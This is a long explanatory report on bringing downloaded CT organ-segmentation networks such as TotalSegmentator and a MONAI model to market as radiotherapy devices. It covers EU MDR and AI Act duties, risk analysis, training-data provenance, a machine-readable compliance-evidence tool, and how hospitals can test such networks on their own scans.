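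The company cannot simply install each new release of the network. It should block automatic updates, read the notes for every release and decide whether the changes affect its product. A fix to the code that writes files may need only a few tests. New weights can perform better on average but worse on some patients, so the company would have to repeat its whole test and may need the notified body's approval before selling the new version.

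### Risk analysis

Under ISO 14971, the company traces each possible fault to the harm it could cause, estimates how likely and how severe that harm is, and reduces the risk. The Basel group provides some starting points. In the model card, Wasserthal and colleagues list missing pieces of the colon and iliac arteries, and confusion between neighbouring vertebrae or ribs. On the GitHub page, they advise users with poor results to check whether the scan's intensity values have been rescaled and whether the patient is in the normal position, with the spine at the bottom of the image.

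That last point is troubleshooting advice for a research user, but it describes a hazard for this company. Radiotherapy staff place some patients face down, for instance to treat the breast or rectum, and the network could then misplace the spinal cord.

The standard ranks a safer design above a protective measure, and a protective measure above a warning. The best solution would be a network that handles both positions. Failing that, the software could read the patient's position from the scan file and produce no outlines for anyone lying face down. A line in the instructions would be the weakest option, because a busy planner may never read it.

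The company will also want to count the planner's correction as a safeguard. It needs evidence that planners notice the software's errors, because people tend to trust a tool that is usually right. It could test this by inserting misplaced outlines and counting how many the planners catch.

### Clinical evaluation

EU guidance divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. The company has to show that the output is clinically relevant, that the software produces it accurately, and that the intended users get the intended benefit. The relevance of a spinal cord outline to radiotherapy is not in dispute. The Basel paper helps show accuracy but not benefit to users, and its figures are for version 1.

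Under the MDR, information counts as clinical data only if it comes from the device itself or from an equivalent device. TotalSegmentator's publisher says it is not a medical device, so a notified body may accept papers about it as background but is unlikely to accept them as clinical data on the company's product.

Such papers can still show the company which kinds of cases to test. *Performance analysis of liver segmentation using nn-UNet TotalSegmentator* (Kleiß, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 67 healthy livers and 55 scans with diseases or anatomical variants of eleven kinds. The company could copy that design for the organs its software covers by deliberately including patients with a curved spine, a metal implant or a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, because a random sample would contain few of them.

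The company also has to choose a better measure than average overlap. A Dice coefficient averaged over 104 structures is a poor guide to accuracy on one thin structure, and two outlines with the same score can have quite different consequences. If the error is on the side away from the tumour, for example, the dose to the cord may hardly change. A more useful test is to make one treatment plan with the network's outline and another with a specialist's, then calculate the dose the real cord would receive under each. The company must keep the public training scans out of this test, since the network was trained on them. It will also need scans from several hospitals, because accuracy can drop at a new site.

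### Cybersecurity and monitoring after sale

By default, TotalSegmentator downloads weights from a server and sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers. Neither connection is suitable for a product that handles patients' scans inside a hospital network. The company can put the weights in its own installer and switch the statistics off. It can also check each weight file against its recorded checksum before loading it, because files in the usual PyTorch format can carry code that runs when a program opens them. The company also has to watch for security holes in every library the network needs. The developers in Basel haven't promised to patch those libraries, so the company must be able to replace one itself and repeat the relevant tests.

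Once the software is on sale, the company usually has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning about it. It must also produce safety reports at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for higher classes. If the hospitals agree to share the planners' corrections, the company could use them to learn what happens in its customers' clinics, which it can't learn from bug reports on GitHub. A sudden rise in corrections to the spinal cord at one hospital might mean that the department has a new scanner or has changed how it positions patients. A fall is harder to interpret because the planners may have stopped looking closely.

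### Training data that the company never collected

The company can do nearly all of the work described so far itself, but Article 10 of the AI Act is harder to meet because it concerns decisions that other people made years earlier. The training, validation and test data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider must also account for where the data came from, why someone first collected them, who labelled and cleaned them, what biases they may contain and what gaps remain.

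The company is unlikely to avoid Article 10's rules on training data by arguing that it trained nothing itself. Under Article 10(6), the rules apply only to test data if a system's development does not use techniques that involve training a model. But Article 10 covers systems that use such techniques, whoever did the training. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must also describe the provider's use of third parties' pre-trained systems and, where relevant, the origin and labelling of the training data. If downloading a network were enough to avoid these requirements, any vendor could avoid them by training its networks in a separate company.

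With TotalSegmentator, the company can answer several of the questions from published material. The scans came from routine care, the developers chose them at random, and an ethics committee in Basel approved their use. The public dataset includes a file showing which scans the developers used for training, validation and testing.

Wasserthal and colleagues started the labels by outlining the first five patients by hand and training a preliminary network on them. They then corrected that network's output on further scans and retrained it as the collection grew. This saves a lot of time, but someone correcting a plausible outline may leave in a small error that they would never have drawn themselves. The final network can learn the error, and a test will not reveal it if the group labelled the test scans in the same way. The company can check for this by asking a radiotherapy specialist to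 outline the cord on a sample of the public scans without seeing the existing labels. The specialist may also find that the labels define the cord differently, since some departments outline the bony canal around it instead.

Representativeness is a bigger problem. Male patients are over-represented in the dataset, according to the model card, so the company would have to test whether the outlines are worse for women. The type of scan may matter more. The Basel scans come from general clinical work, whereas radiotherapy patients are scanned on a flat couch, often in a mask or moulded support that keeps them still. The dataset could therefore be a poor match for planning scans even if it represents a hospital's routine CT work very well.

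The company can ask about the scans that the Basel group has not released, but the group does not have to answer. The company could also stop depending on those scans by training its own network on the public ones, following the instructions on the GitHub page. It would then know every scan behind its weights, have its own training records and be able to add planning scans from partner hospitals. However, the Basel group's published accuracy would not apply to the new network, and the company would have to check that the dataset's licence allows this use. It would still not know why the group left other scans out. Even so, retraining looks like the best way to meet Article 10 for a company that can afford it. This is possible only because the group published scans as well as weights.

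### What notified bodies ask

Notified bodies already ask about AI under the existing device rules, without waiting for the AI Act. In November 2024, two of their associations adopted a joint 28-page questionnaire for this purpose, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). Its premise, as summarised in GMP Compliance's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, is that a manufacturer can achieve safety only by controlling the process over the whole life cycle. The questions therefore concern processes and set no specific requirements for products, such as a Dice coefficient that would guarantee a pass.

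A pre-trained network fits awkwardly into this approach because the Basel group selected the scans, labelled them and trained the network, so the company can describe those stages only second-hand. The company can use its own records to document why it chose this network over others, how it checked the published data, what it tested and how it will handle updates. If it cites a journal article to answer a question about labelling, it should expect to be asked what it did to verify the article.

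IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, raises the same difficulty. It treats data collection and model building as separate steps in a cycle that runs from planning to the product's retirement, and in this case an organisation other than the company carried out both.

Team-NB left the AI Act's specific requirements out of the questionnaire and announced a comprehensive revision to add them. It also noted that these requirements overlap considerably with existing rules and standards, so the company would be unwise to wait until 2028 to prepare the file on its training data.

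### Whether device makers should answer to both laws

Article 10 may never apply to the company directly. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The MDR is in Section A, so makers of high-risk AI devices must meet the requirements of both laws. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The Commission only has to take them into account when it writes rules under those products' own laws.

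On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Two committees had already backed a wider package of changes to the Act by 101 votes to 9, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary from a Portuguese research institute, describes the amendment as a major restructuring that shifts the laws in Section A to Section B. Parliament and the member states dropped the move in their May compromise, so devices were still in Section A when the amended Act took effect in July.

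The Commission had already proposed the same move for devices in COM(2025) 1023, its bill of 16 December 2025 to simplify the MDR. The bill would put the MDR and the related law on laboratory tests in Section B. It would also change the rules for in-house devices, which matter for the Leipzig case.

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, supports the move. It argues mainly that both laws require risk management, a quality system, technical documentation and monitoring, and that duplicating these requirements raises costs and slows access to new devices. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) partly supports the complaint about costs, reporting that an official evaluation of the existing device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. But those problems arose under the device rules alone, before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied to devices.

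Health Action International, a non-profit group that campaigns on medicines and health technology, wants devices to stay under the AI Act. The MDR requires a device to be safe and perform as intended, but has no equivalent of the detailed requirements on training data and bias in Article 10 of the AI Act. Patients from groups that are rare in the training data would be most at risk if those requirements did not apply.

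CPME, which represents national medical associations across Europe, considers the issue from the perspective of doctors, who have to work with these systems. The AI Act requires providers to design them for human oversight and hospitals to assign that oversight to competent staff. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer), a CPME member, broadly supports the reform's aims in *Vorschläge zur Regulierung von Medizinprodukten mit KI* (2026), but wants human oversight and deployers' duties either to remain in the AI Act or to appear expressly in the MDR.

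The two sides disagree mainly about which requirements would survive the move. The duplication argument is convincing for quality systems and documentation, although the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine much of that paperwork. It fails for the AI Act's Article 10, on training data, because the MDR has few equivalent rules. If the Commission added such rules to the MDR before the move took effect, both sides could get most of what they want. But Gilbert, a supporter of the move quoted by Medical Device Network, expects a "disorderly transition".

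Section B would spare the outlining company relatively little work. It would still need its clinical evaluation, its risk file and its answers for the notified body, and the public Basel data already cover much of what Article 10 requires. Companies whose networks come with no data records would benefit most, although those are the networks whose data a patient would most want someone to ask about.

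Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, criticised exemptions from the AI Act and a reduction in independent testing. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from such testing. The criticism suggests that the move to Section B is still in the bill. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and until they do, the company has to plan for Article 10 to apply from 2 August 2028.

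## Compliance evidence generated automatically for a downloaded CT network

Software can automatically keep some of the records a company needs for a CE mark, such as the model weights and libraries it used and the test results. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (April 2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues tested a free tool that collects these records while a model runs. They used it on two models: a loan-applicant scoring model they trained themselves and a CT segmentation network they downloaded.

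In the second situation, which they call the "manufacturer-as-deployer case", a hospital or software company integrates someone else's model and must still show compliance with the AI Act. The name fits a hospital better than a company, because a company's customers are the deployers. But on the MDCG's reading, hospitals have no high-risk duties for their in-house devices, so the tool is mainly relevant to companies.

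Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the Spanish company that develops the tool. The other three authors work at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and declare no competing interests. The tool will stay free, but Venturalítica also plans a cloud service for enterprises. In its profile *Venturalitica*, the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab describes medical AI as the company's entry point.

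### How the tool works

The tool uses the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a machine-readable format from NIST, the US standards institute, for recording security requirements and the results of checks. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, compare it to the shipping container because a standard format lets organisations pass records between their systems without reworking them each time. OSCAL was designed for cybersecurity, so Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16 properties for AI, including the reason for a threshold and the risk that a check addresses.

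The process has four steps:

1. The company writes a policy file containing its controls. Each control names a metric and the threshold that the result must meet.
2. A developer wraps the code that runs the network in the tool's own code. This starts seven probes, small programs that record things like file hashes, software components and the computing environment.
3. An engine calculates each metric and compares it with the threshold.
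4. The engine writes a finding for each control. If a control fails, it also records an open risk and adds an item to a list of problems to fix.

The paper's sample control is for the loan model and compares outcomes for women and men. The table uses invented numbers to show what a control for the CT network could look like. It covers the oesophagus because the network does not label the spinal cord, an omission that would by itself rule the network out for the outlining company's full product.

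| Property | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `control-id` | oesophagus-dice | Identifies the control |
| `metric_key` | dice_esophagus | Selects the calculation, which the company may have to add to the tool |
| `input:dimension` | gender | Requests separate results for women and men |
| `operator` | >= | Sets how to compare the result with the threshold |
| `threshold` | 0.80 | Sets the lowest acceptable Dice coefficient |
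| `threshold_justification` | Two specialists who outlined the same 40 scans agreed at 0.82 | Gives the reason for the threshold |
| `lifecycle_phase` | validation | Applies the control to the network's output |
| `enforcement_mode` | block | Stops the run if the control fails |
| `risk_id` | R-012 | Points to "misplaced oesophagus" in the risk analysis |

If the network scores 0.84 for men and 0.76 for women, the engine marks the control as not satisfied and opens a risk listing the metric, the score, the threshold and the affected group. It then stops the run. In "warn" mode it would only alert the developer, and in "monitor" mode it would only log the result.

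A notified body may find the reason for the threshold the most useful part of the control, since 0.80 means little by itself. But Venturalítica's *Policy Authoring Guide* requires only the metric, the threshold and the operator, so a policy will run without any reasons. The tool also cannot judge whether a reason is sound. NIST allows OSCAL properties to hold arbitrary values, so a file can pass the official format check even if its justification is "industry practice".

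### What the experiment reported

For the medical case, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues used a network built with MONAI, an open-source framework for AI in medical imaging. They describe it as pre-trained to segment 105 structures. Their policy had controls for three metrics, broken down by patients' age and gender:

- the Dice coefficient
- sensitivity, the share of an organ's points that the network finds
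- specificity, the share of points outside the organ that it correctly leaves out

The engine produced 37 rows of results. The component list contained MONAI 1.3, PyTorch 2.1 and 47 other packages they depend on. The probes also recorded the graphics processor and its software version. None of this required changing the code that runs the network.

The experiment therefore shows that the tool can process a downloaded network and write valid files about it, but it does not show that the network is accurate, because the paper gives no scores or thresholds for the medical case. The paper also omits the number of patients tested and the source of their scans. If the scans came from the public TotalSegmentator dataset, the network may have been trained on some of them.

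The 37 rows cannot include a separate result for every structure, since even one metric would need more than 100 rows. The results must cover only a few structures or be whole-body averages, which can hide errors in thin organs.

The paper does report results for the loan model, but two of them are hard to reconcile. A table gives the ratio between women's and men's outcomes as 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80. The text gives rates of 35.16% and 27.68%, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may come from different subsets of the data, but the paper does not explain the difference. A notified body that received only a "pass" would have no reason to ask about it.

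Cilla Ugarte and colleagues argue that automatic records are cheaper and more up to date than reports that staff write afterwards. They cite savings of 40–70% from compliance software in general, but did not measure time or cost in their own experiment. The argument is still plausible for updates, because a company that has to repeat its whole test for every new set of weights would benefit from reusing the same policy file.

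### What the records prove

The most useful record for a downloaded network is probably the hash of its weights, which is also the checksum the company needs anyway. The tool uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A model's name is not enough to identify the weights a product uses. The file list for MONAI's *wholeBody_ct_segmentation* has two sets of weights, one for scans at 1.5 mm and one for scans at 3 mm. Both files are 75.2 MB, and a developer could easily load the wrong one. If the company recorded the hash of the weights file during its tests, a notified body can check that the product contains the same weights. After an injury, the company could also show a court which weights produced the patient's outline, provided it had logged the hash at the time.

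But a hash doesn't show how the weights were produced, so even a network trained on mislabelled scans has a valid hash. The table lists the limits of all seven probes, based mainly on the tool's documentation, Venturalítica's *Probes Reference*.

| Probe | What it records | What the record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Hashes of the input and output files that the developer lists | How anyone trained the weights or labelled the scans |
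| Software components | Python packages and their versions | Whether the packages have faults that matter for this product |
| Environment | Operating system, Python version and working folder | Whether someone replaced a file in that folder |
| Code trace | The script, the functions it calls, its running time and whether it crashed | Whether the script calculates the metric correctly |
| Hardware | Peak memory and number of processors | Whether the software works on a customer's computer |
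| Carbon | Estimated emissions | Anything about safety |
| Policy check | Whether the developer ran a policy | Whether the network passed it |

The component list is the next most useful record. If someone discovers a security hole in one version of PyTorch, the company can search its lists for every affected release. It can also use the list to identify its SOUP. The current MONAI release, for example, specifies MONAI 1.4.0 and PyTorch 2.4.0, so a company that combined it with the older versions from the experiment would see the mismatch in the list. The company would still have to judge whether the mismatch matters.

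According to the paper, the integrity probe hashes the data and the weights. But according to the documentation, that probe covers only the operating system, Python version and folder, and another probe hashes files if the developer gives their paths. A company should therefore give the path to the weights file and check that its hash appears in the output.

Several of the tool's default settings could also make a record look more complete than it is:

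- If a probe fails, for instance because a package is missing, the run continues without a warning.
- If the developer forgets to supply the network's predictions, the tool skips the accuracy controls instead of failing them. A strict mode that fails on missing metrics exists, but it is off by default.
- The policy check sets a field called `is_compliant` to "true" once a developer has run any policy, even if the network failed every control.
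- The developer can type in scores calculated elsewhere, as Venturalítica's *API Reference* explains. The engine then compares them with the thresholds without seeing a scan.

These settings are reasonable for a tool meant to help developers as they work, but Venturalítica also advertises that it turns code into "Legal Evidence". The records are stored in an ordinary folder on the company's computer, and the paper describes no digital signature that would reveal later changes. A notified body would also want the test scans, the reference outlines and the network's outlines, so that it could recalculate some of the scores itself.

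### Duties that the tool does not cover

The tool addresses Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which run from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity, but it provides little evidence about a downloaded network's training data. In the loan case, the policy checked the data before training. The CT network had already been trained, so the engine could only test its output, which leaves the Article 10 questions about the training scans open.

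Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge leaving out Article 16, which lists a provider's obligations, and Article 17, on the quality management system. This is a serious gap for a device maker, because the notified body must also assess the quality system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes this requirement explicit in its new version of Article 43(3). The tool also does not monitor the product after sale or report incidents. The paper outlines a second program that could apply the same policy file to a product in use, but treats it as hypothetical.

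The paper also cites the wrong part of the AI Act for medical devices. It treats both test cases as high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. That list includes credit scoring, but medical devices become high-risk through Article 6(1) and Annex I. Point 5(a) of Annex III, which the paper cites for devices, covers eligibility for public benefits and services.

The mistake affects how a company would plan its work. Most providers under Annex III can assess their own systems, but the company making the outlining software needs a notified body. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives a deadline of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, eight months before the one for medical devices. The paper's date of August 2026 was the original deadline for Annex III systems and never applied to medical devices. The July amendment has since replaced it for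 credit scoring. The controls would still be usable because Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems under either annex.

For now, a company would also need to turn the output into ordinary documents. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues accept that authorities or notified bodies would have to recognise the format before they could process the files automatically.

### Where the MONAI network came from

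The paper does not name the weights file, but its description closely matches a MONAI network in NVIDIA's online catalogue. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *monai_wholebody_ct_segmentation*, that network has 105 output channels, 104 for anatomical structures and one for the background. The paper's "105 anatomical structures" therefore probably includes the background.

The public TotalSegmentator dataset contains the Basel group's scans and labels. The MONAI team merged the labels, used the data to train a different type of network from the Basel group's, and released the weights. An integrator who downloads those weights is two steps away from the people who know how the labels were made.

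The integrator cannot use the Basel group's average Dice coefficient of 0.943, because it belongs to another network. MONAI's data sheet for the weights the integrator downloaded, *Whole Body CT Segmentation*, gives a mean of 0.8. The two figures may come from different test scans, so the gap does not show how much worse the MONAI network is. The data sheet also calls the network an example that is "not to be used for diagnostic purposes".

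The integrator has to describe the training data using information from two publishers. The MONAI card gives the training settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the image patches, but details of the dataset have to come from the Basel project. The card omits the dataset version, although the 104 structures suggest it was the first. It also doesn't list the training scans, so the integrator has to exclude all of the public scans from its tests. The open-source exemption very probably covers both publishers.

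Repeating the training would not confirm the account either. The MONAI team warns that its training process is not deterministic, so the same scans and settings can produce slightly different weights. The new file could therefore have a different hash even if everything on the card were true.

If the Basel group fixes a label, the MONAI weights stay the same until someone retrains the network, so the correction may not reach the integrator. In *Nvidia blog on segmentation of torsos and brains*, a discussion on the forum for the image viewer 3D Slicer, a contributor expected TotalSegmentator to keep improving but did not know whether the MONAI team planned to keep improving its copy. The integrator therefore has to follow both projects' bug reports and work out whether a fault in the Basel labels could have passed into the MONAI network.

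The licences for the weights and the dataset also need separate checks. MONAI releases the weights under Apache 2.0, without any warranty. According to the card, the dataset's original authors reserve all rights in it. The dataset's terms matter mainly to an integrator that retrains the network.

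## Testing a downloaded network on a hospital's own scans

The accuracy figure in a paper or model card comes from the publisher's test scans and reference outlines. A hospital that downloads the network has its own scanners and patients, and its specialists may draw the same organs differently. So the hospital should test the network on its own scans before planners use the network's outlines.

### Why a published score does not carry over

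Scanners and their settings affect how an organ looks in the image. According to *VIBESegmentator*, the MRI version of TotalSegmentator had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.68 on the kind of scan made in large population studies. A network trained for those scans reached 0.91 on the same 44 structures.

Some scans produce no outline at all. In *FlashSegmentator* (2026), TotalSegmentator's standard software failed on 16 of the 89 CT scans in the project's official test set because the orientation data in their file headers were slightly inexact. The researchers reported results for only the other 73. Excluding failed scans is reasonable when comparing computing speed, but a hospital should count each one as a failure.

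Disease can also greatly change the result. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) shows a patient with a large mass at the left kidney. The network labelled part of the mass as kidney, so its outline had a volume of 416 ml, compared with 96 ml in the reference.

Differences in how networks outline an organ matter even when no outline is wrong. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six open-source networks on the same chest scans. The heart outlines from TotalSegmentator 2.6 and two related networks agreed almost perfectly, but those from CADS were smaller, apparently because CADS leaves out the atria and the large vessels. Either definition is usable, but the average dose to the heart depends on which one is used, so a department's dose limit set for one definition could be too strict or too lenient for outlines that follow the other.

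Published scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models* describes a test of ten types of network on 100 scans from a dataset they had not been trained on. All ten scored lower than before, and one fell from 0.885 to 0.756, but their ranking stayed much the same.

### What the Dice coefficient misses

The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap between two outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. Suppose a specialist's outline of an organ contains 1,000 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. The network's outline contains 900 voxels, 800 of which are also in the specialist's. The coefficient is (2 × 800) / (1,000 + 900), or about 0.84.

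This calculation depends on how many voxels are wrong, but not on where they are. Suppose two networks outline a spinal cord 40 cm long and 1 cm wide. Network A's outline is perfect except for a 1 cm stretch, where it is a centimetre too far to one side and misses the cord. Network B's outline is 1 mm too thin all round, along the whole cord. A scores 0.975 and B scores 0.78. But A's error could be disastrous next to a tumour, because radiation damage at one level of the cord can paralyse everything below it. B's error hardly matters, because planners normally add a margin of a few millimetres around the cord.

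A surface distance measures how far apart the two boundaries are. A program calculates the distance from each point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other. The average of these distances is the mean surface distance, and the largest is the Hausdorff distance. Researchers often use the 95th percentile instead of the largest distance so that a few stray voxels have less effect on the result.

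| Measure | Network A: 1 cm stretch displaced | Network B: 1 mm too thin throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 0.975 | 0.78 |
| Mean surface distance | under 0.2 mm | 1 mm |
| 95th percentile of the distances | about 0 mm | 1 mm |
| Hausdorff distance (the largest) | 10 mm | 1 mm |

Only the Hausdorff distance shows network A's error. The mean averages the error with the smaller distances elsewhere, and the 95th percentile leaves out the worst 5% of the boundary, where the error lies. For an organ like the spinal cord, a hospital should therefore look at the Hausdorff distance or check every slice.

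The Dice coefficient also penalises the same boundary error more heavily in small organs. If a network draws a spherical organ 2 mm too small on every side, the score is 0.897 for an organ with a radius of 30 mm and 0.885 for one of 27 mm. Women's organs are smaller on average, so women can get lower scores than men for the same boundary errors. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) treats this as a bias in the measure. A hospital that compares men and women should report surface distances as well.

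### What outside tests have found

Wheeler, Khaing and colleagues (2025) tested TotalSegmentator and a similar free network, MOOSE, on 24 lung cancer patients from a multi-centre trial in *Comparison of multi-organ CT image segmentation tools*. A clinician with seven years' experience had outlined the brain, lungs, kidneys and liver. Compared with those outlines, TotalSegmentator had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.79 and MOOSE 0.76. The Basel group's average for TotalSegmentator was 0.943 over all 104 structures.

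Part of the gap probably comes from the reference outlines. The clinician left tumours out of the lungs, whereas TotalSegmentator tended to draw a lung of normal shape. Both networks scored about 0.70 on the kidneys, which is surprisingly low for organs that are usually easy to outline. The clinician worked from both PET and CT images, and kidneys move as the patient breathes, so the two may not have matched exactly.

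The kidney results also show why one measure is not enough. On the left kidney, both networks had a Dice coefficient of 0.70 and a mean surface distance of about 3.5 mm. But the average Hausdorff distance was 25 mm for TotalSegmentator and 162 mm for MOOSE, which had labelled image artefacts far from the kidney as part of it. A planner would notice this error, but a program that calculates kidney dose automatically might not.

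Xu, Navarro and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *CADS*, comparing their own network with TotalSegmentator on 2,864 scans from radiotherapy patients at University Hospital Zurich. Clinicians had drawn or approved the reference outlines during routine care. The CADS network was more accurate on most of the 38 structures, with a lead of 23 percentage points for the brainstem and about 20 for the parotid glands, which planners try to spare from radiation. Its average lead on 18 public datasets had been only 2.4 points, so a hospital that relied on that average could have badly underestimated the difference for these organs.

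A radiation oncologist then reviewed three cases for each structure and found most of the CADS outlines acceptable for planning. These cases all scored near the median, so the review covered typical outlines and not the worst ones, which are more likely to harm a patient. The oncologist also worked alone and was not blinded. Xu and colleagues accept that the review does not demonstrate clinical usefulness.

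Clinics can find such failures before they use a program on a new group of patients. Thibodeau‐Antonacci, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *Trade‐off of different deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation approaches for treatment planning*, tested LimbusAI, a commercial program that their Montreal clinic already used and that its developers had validated on adults. They tested it on scans of children who needed radiation to the whole brain and spine, 27 from a hospital in Memphis and 16 from Montreal. Specialists had outlined 18 organs on each scan. In younger children, LimbusAI often cut off the lower end of the oesophagus or confused it with the windpipe, and the Dice coefficient for the oesophagus was below 0.5 at both hospitals.

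The same group also trained nnU-Net, the free framework behind TotalSegmentator, on 115 children's scans from Memphis. The resulting model did well on organs in the body but confused left and right structures in the head, such as the lenses of the eyes. Training on children's scans therefore removed some failures and introduced others. The reference outlines also differed between the two hospitals because each followed its own standards.

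### Differences between patient groups

Age clearly affects performance. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, cites a study in which TotalSegmentator had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in children. The results were worst in children under five, and the scores for the adrenal glands fell by 40–49%. A hospital can deal with this by limiting the intended purpose to adults and making the software reject children's scans, but it could hardly exclude women or an ethnic group in the same way.

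The evidence on race is mixed, so a hospital cannot assume either that a network's accuracy differs by race or that it doesn't. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, researchers trained networks on different proportions of Black and White patients and tested them on 32 matched pairs. Only the network trained entirely on White patients scored significantly higher for White patients. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) compared methods for outlining a small brain structure and found that nnU-Net was the only one whose accuracy did not depend on whether the training and test patients were of the same race.

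A reassuring result can be misleading if software drew the reference outlines. In *False Confidence* (2026), a network had a Dice coefficient of 0.947 on 228 neck scans, with no significant difference by sex, race or age. But experts had outlined only 76 of those scans, and on these the network scored 0.897. This implies a score of about 0.97 on the rest, which software had outlined. If the network and that software make the same error on women's scans, comparing their outlines will not reveal it. Human specialists should draw the reference outlines for any comparison of patient groups.

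### How many scans a test needs

Suppose the hospital tests 60 scans and finds a mean Dice coefficient of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error of the mean is 0.06/√60, or about 0.008. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.885 to 0.915. This estimate of the mean is precise enough for most purposes.

If only ten of the patients are over 80, and their scores have the same mean and spread, their standard error is 0.019. The multiplier also rises from 2.0 to about 2.3, because ten scans give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval becomes 0.86 to 0.94, so the network could be noticeably worse for these patients without the test showing it.

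Estimating a network's failure rate takes more scans than estimating its average performance. If the true failure rate is 4.9%, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 scans is still (1 − 0.049)^60, or about 5%. A test with no failures in 60 scans is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in 20. In a department that plans treatment for 1,000 patients a year, that rate would mean almost 50 failures a year.

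| Scans tested | 95% interval for a mean of 0.90 | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 26% |
| 60 | 0.885 to 0.915 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 0.889 to 0.911 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0.893 to 0.907 | 1.0% |

In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a radiology resident looked through 120 randomly chosen outlines of the brain's ventricles and saw no major failure. Even if the resident missed nothing, the true rate of major failures could still have been 2.5%.

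A network with a good average score can also do poorly on many scans. In *Radiologist-guided multimodal fusion network for differentiating parotid tumors on 3D non-contrast CT*, a network for parotid gland tumours had a median Dice coefficient of 0.827 on 347 patients, but about 8% scored below roughly 0.70. The hospital should report both the mean and the number of scans that fall below its limit.

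A random sample of scans is unlikely to include the rarest patients unless it is very large. About one person in 10,000 has the organs of the chest and abdomen in mirror image. Rassekh simulated this in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (2026) by flipping ordinary scans from left to right. On 180 flipped scans, TotalSegmentator 2.18.0 almost never found the spleen, gallbladder or inferior vena cava in the right place, and it found only part of the liver. In one example, it labelled the liver as spleen.

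The mirror test needs no reference outlines because it compares the network's results on the original scan and a flipped copy. At full resolution, the two runs took a total of under three minutes per scan. A hospital could test 60 scans in an afternoon and then decide to outline such patients' scans by hand.

### Designing a defensible local test

The hospital should write down its acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise staff may be tempted to choose a limit that the network has already met. Rassekh's first rule was flawed because it counted small organs the network had missed as left-right confusions. Rassekh reported the flaw, wrote a new rule and applied it to a third collection of scans not used in the earlier work. A hospital that has to change its limits should likewise test again on new scans.

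Each organ needs its own limits for the typical error and the worst acceptable error. The difference between two specialists' outlines of the same organ is a sensible guide. If they usually agree on the spinal cord's boundary to within 1.5 mm, a 0.5 mm limit for the network makes little sense, and a 4 mm limit would be hard to defend.

The test scans should come from a run of consecutive patients, to show what planners will see in an ordinary month, and from a separate group of difficult cases. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, researchers at the University of Yamanashi in Japan divided 69 radiotherapy patients into those with typical anatomy and those with marked deformations or image artefacts. The hospital should report results for the two groups separately, because a combined average would depend on how many difficult cases it included.

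The hospital also has to record every scan it leaves out of its test. Krishnaswamy, Bontempi and colleagues (2023), in *Enrichment of the NLST and NSCLC-Radiomics computed tomography collections with AI-derived annotations*, excluded scans with missing or overlapping slices or uneven spacing before running a downloaded network. These filters are sensible, but if a hospital uses them in its test, the finished software must apply them to patients' scans too.

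At least two specialists should outline each scan independently, starting from an unmarked image so that they do not carry over the network's errors. With only one specialist, a low score for the network could reflect that person's habits. *Evaluation of segmentation accuracy and the improvement of time effectiveness* describes a more thorough design, in which four people with different levels of experience outlined the organs of each of 23 patients.

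The hospital must also check that the network's developers did not train it on the test scans. Such overlap is common with public data. *NativeSeg* (2026) reports that 53 of the 65 patients in TotalSegmentator's test set appear in the training list of another network, SAT. A hospital's own scans are safer, but the hospital may have contributed some of them to a public archive years ago. CADS, for instance, includes scans from more than 100 centres in 16 countries. Scans made after the network's release avoid the problem.

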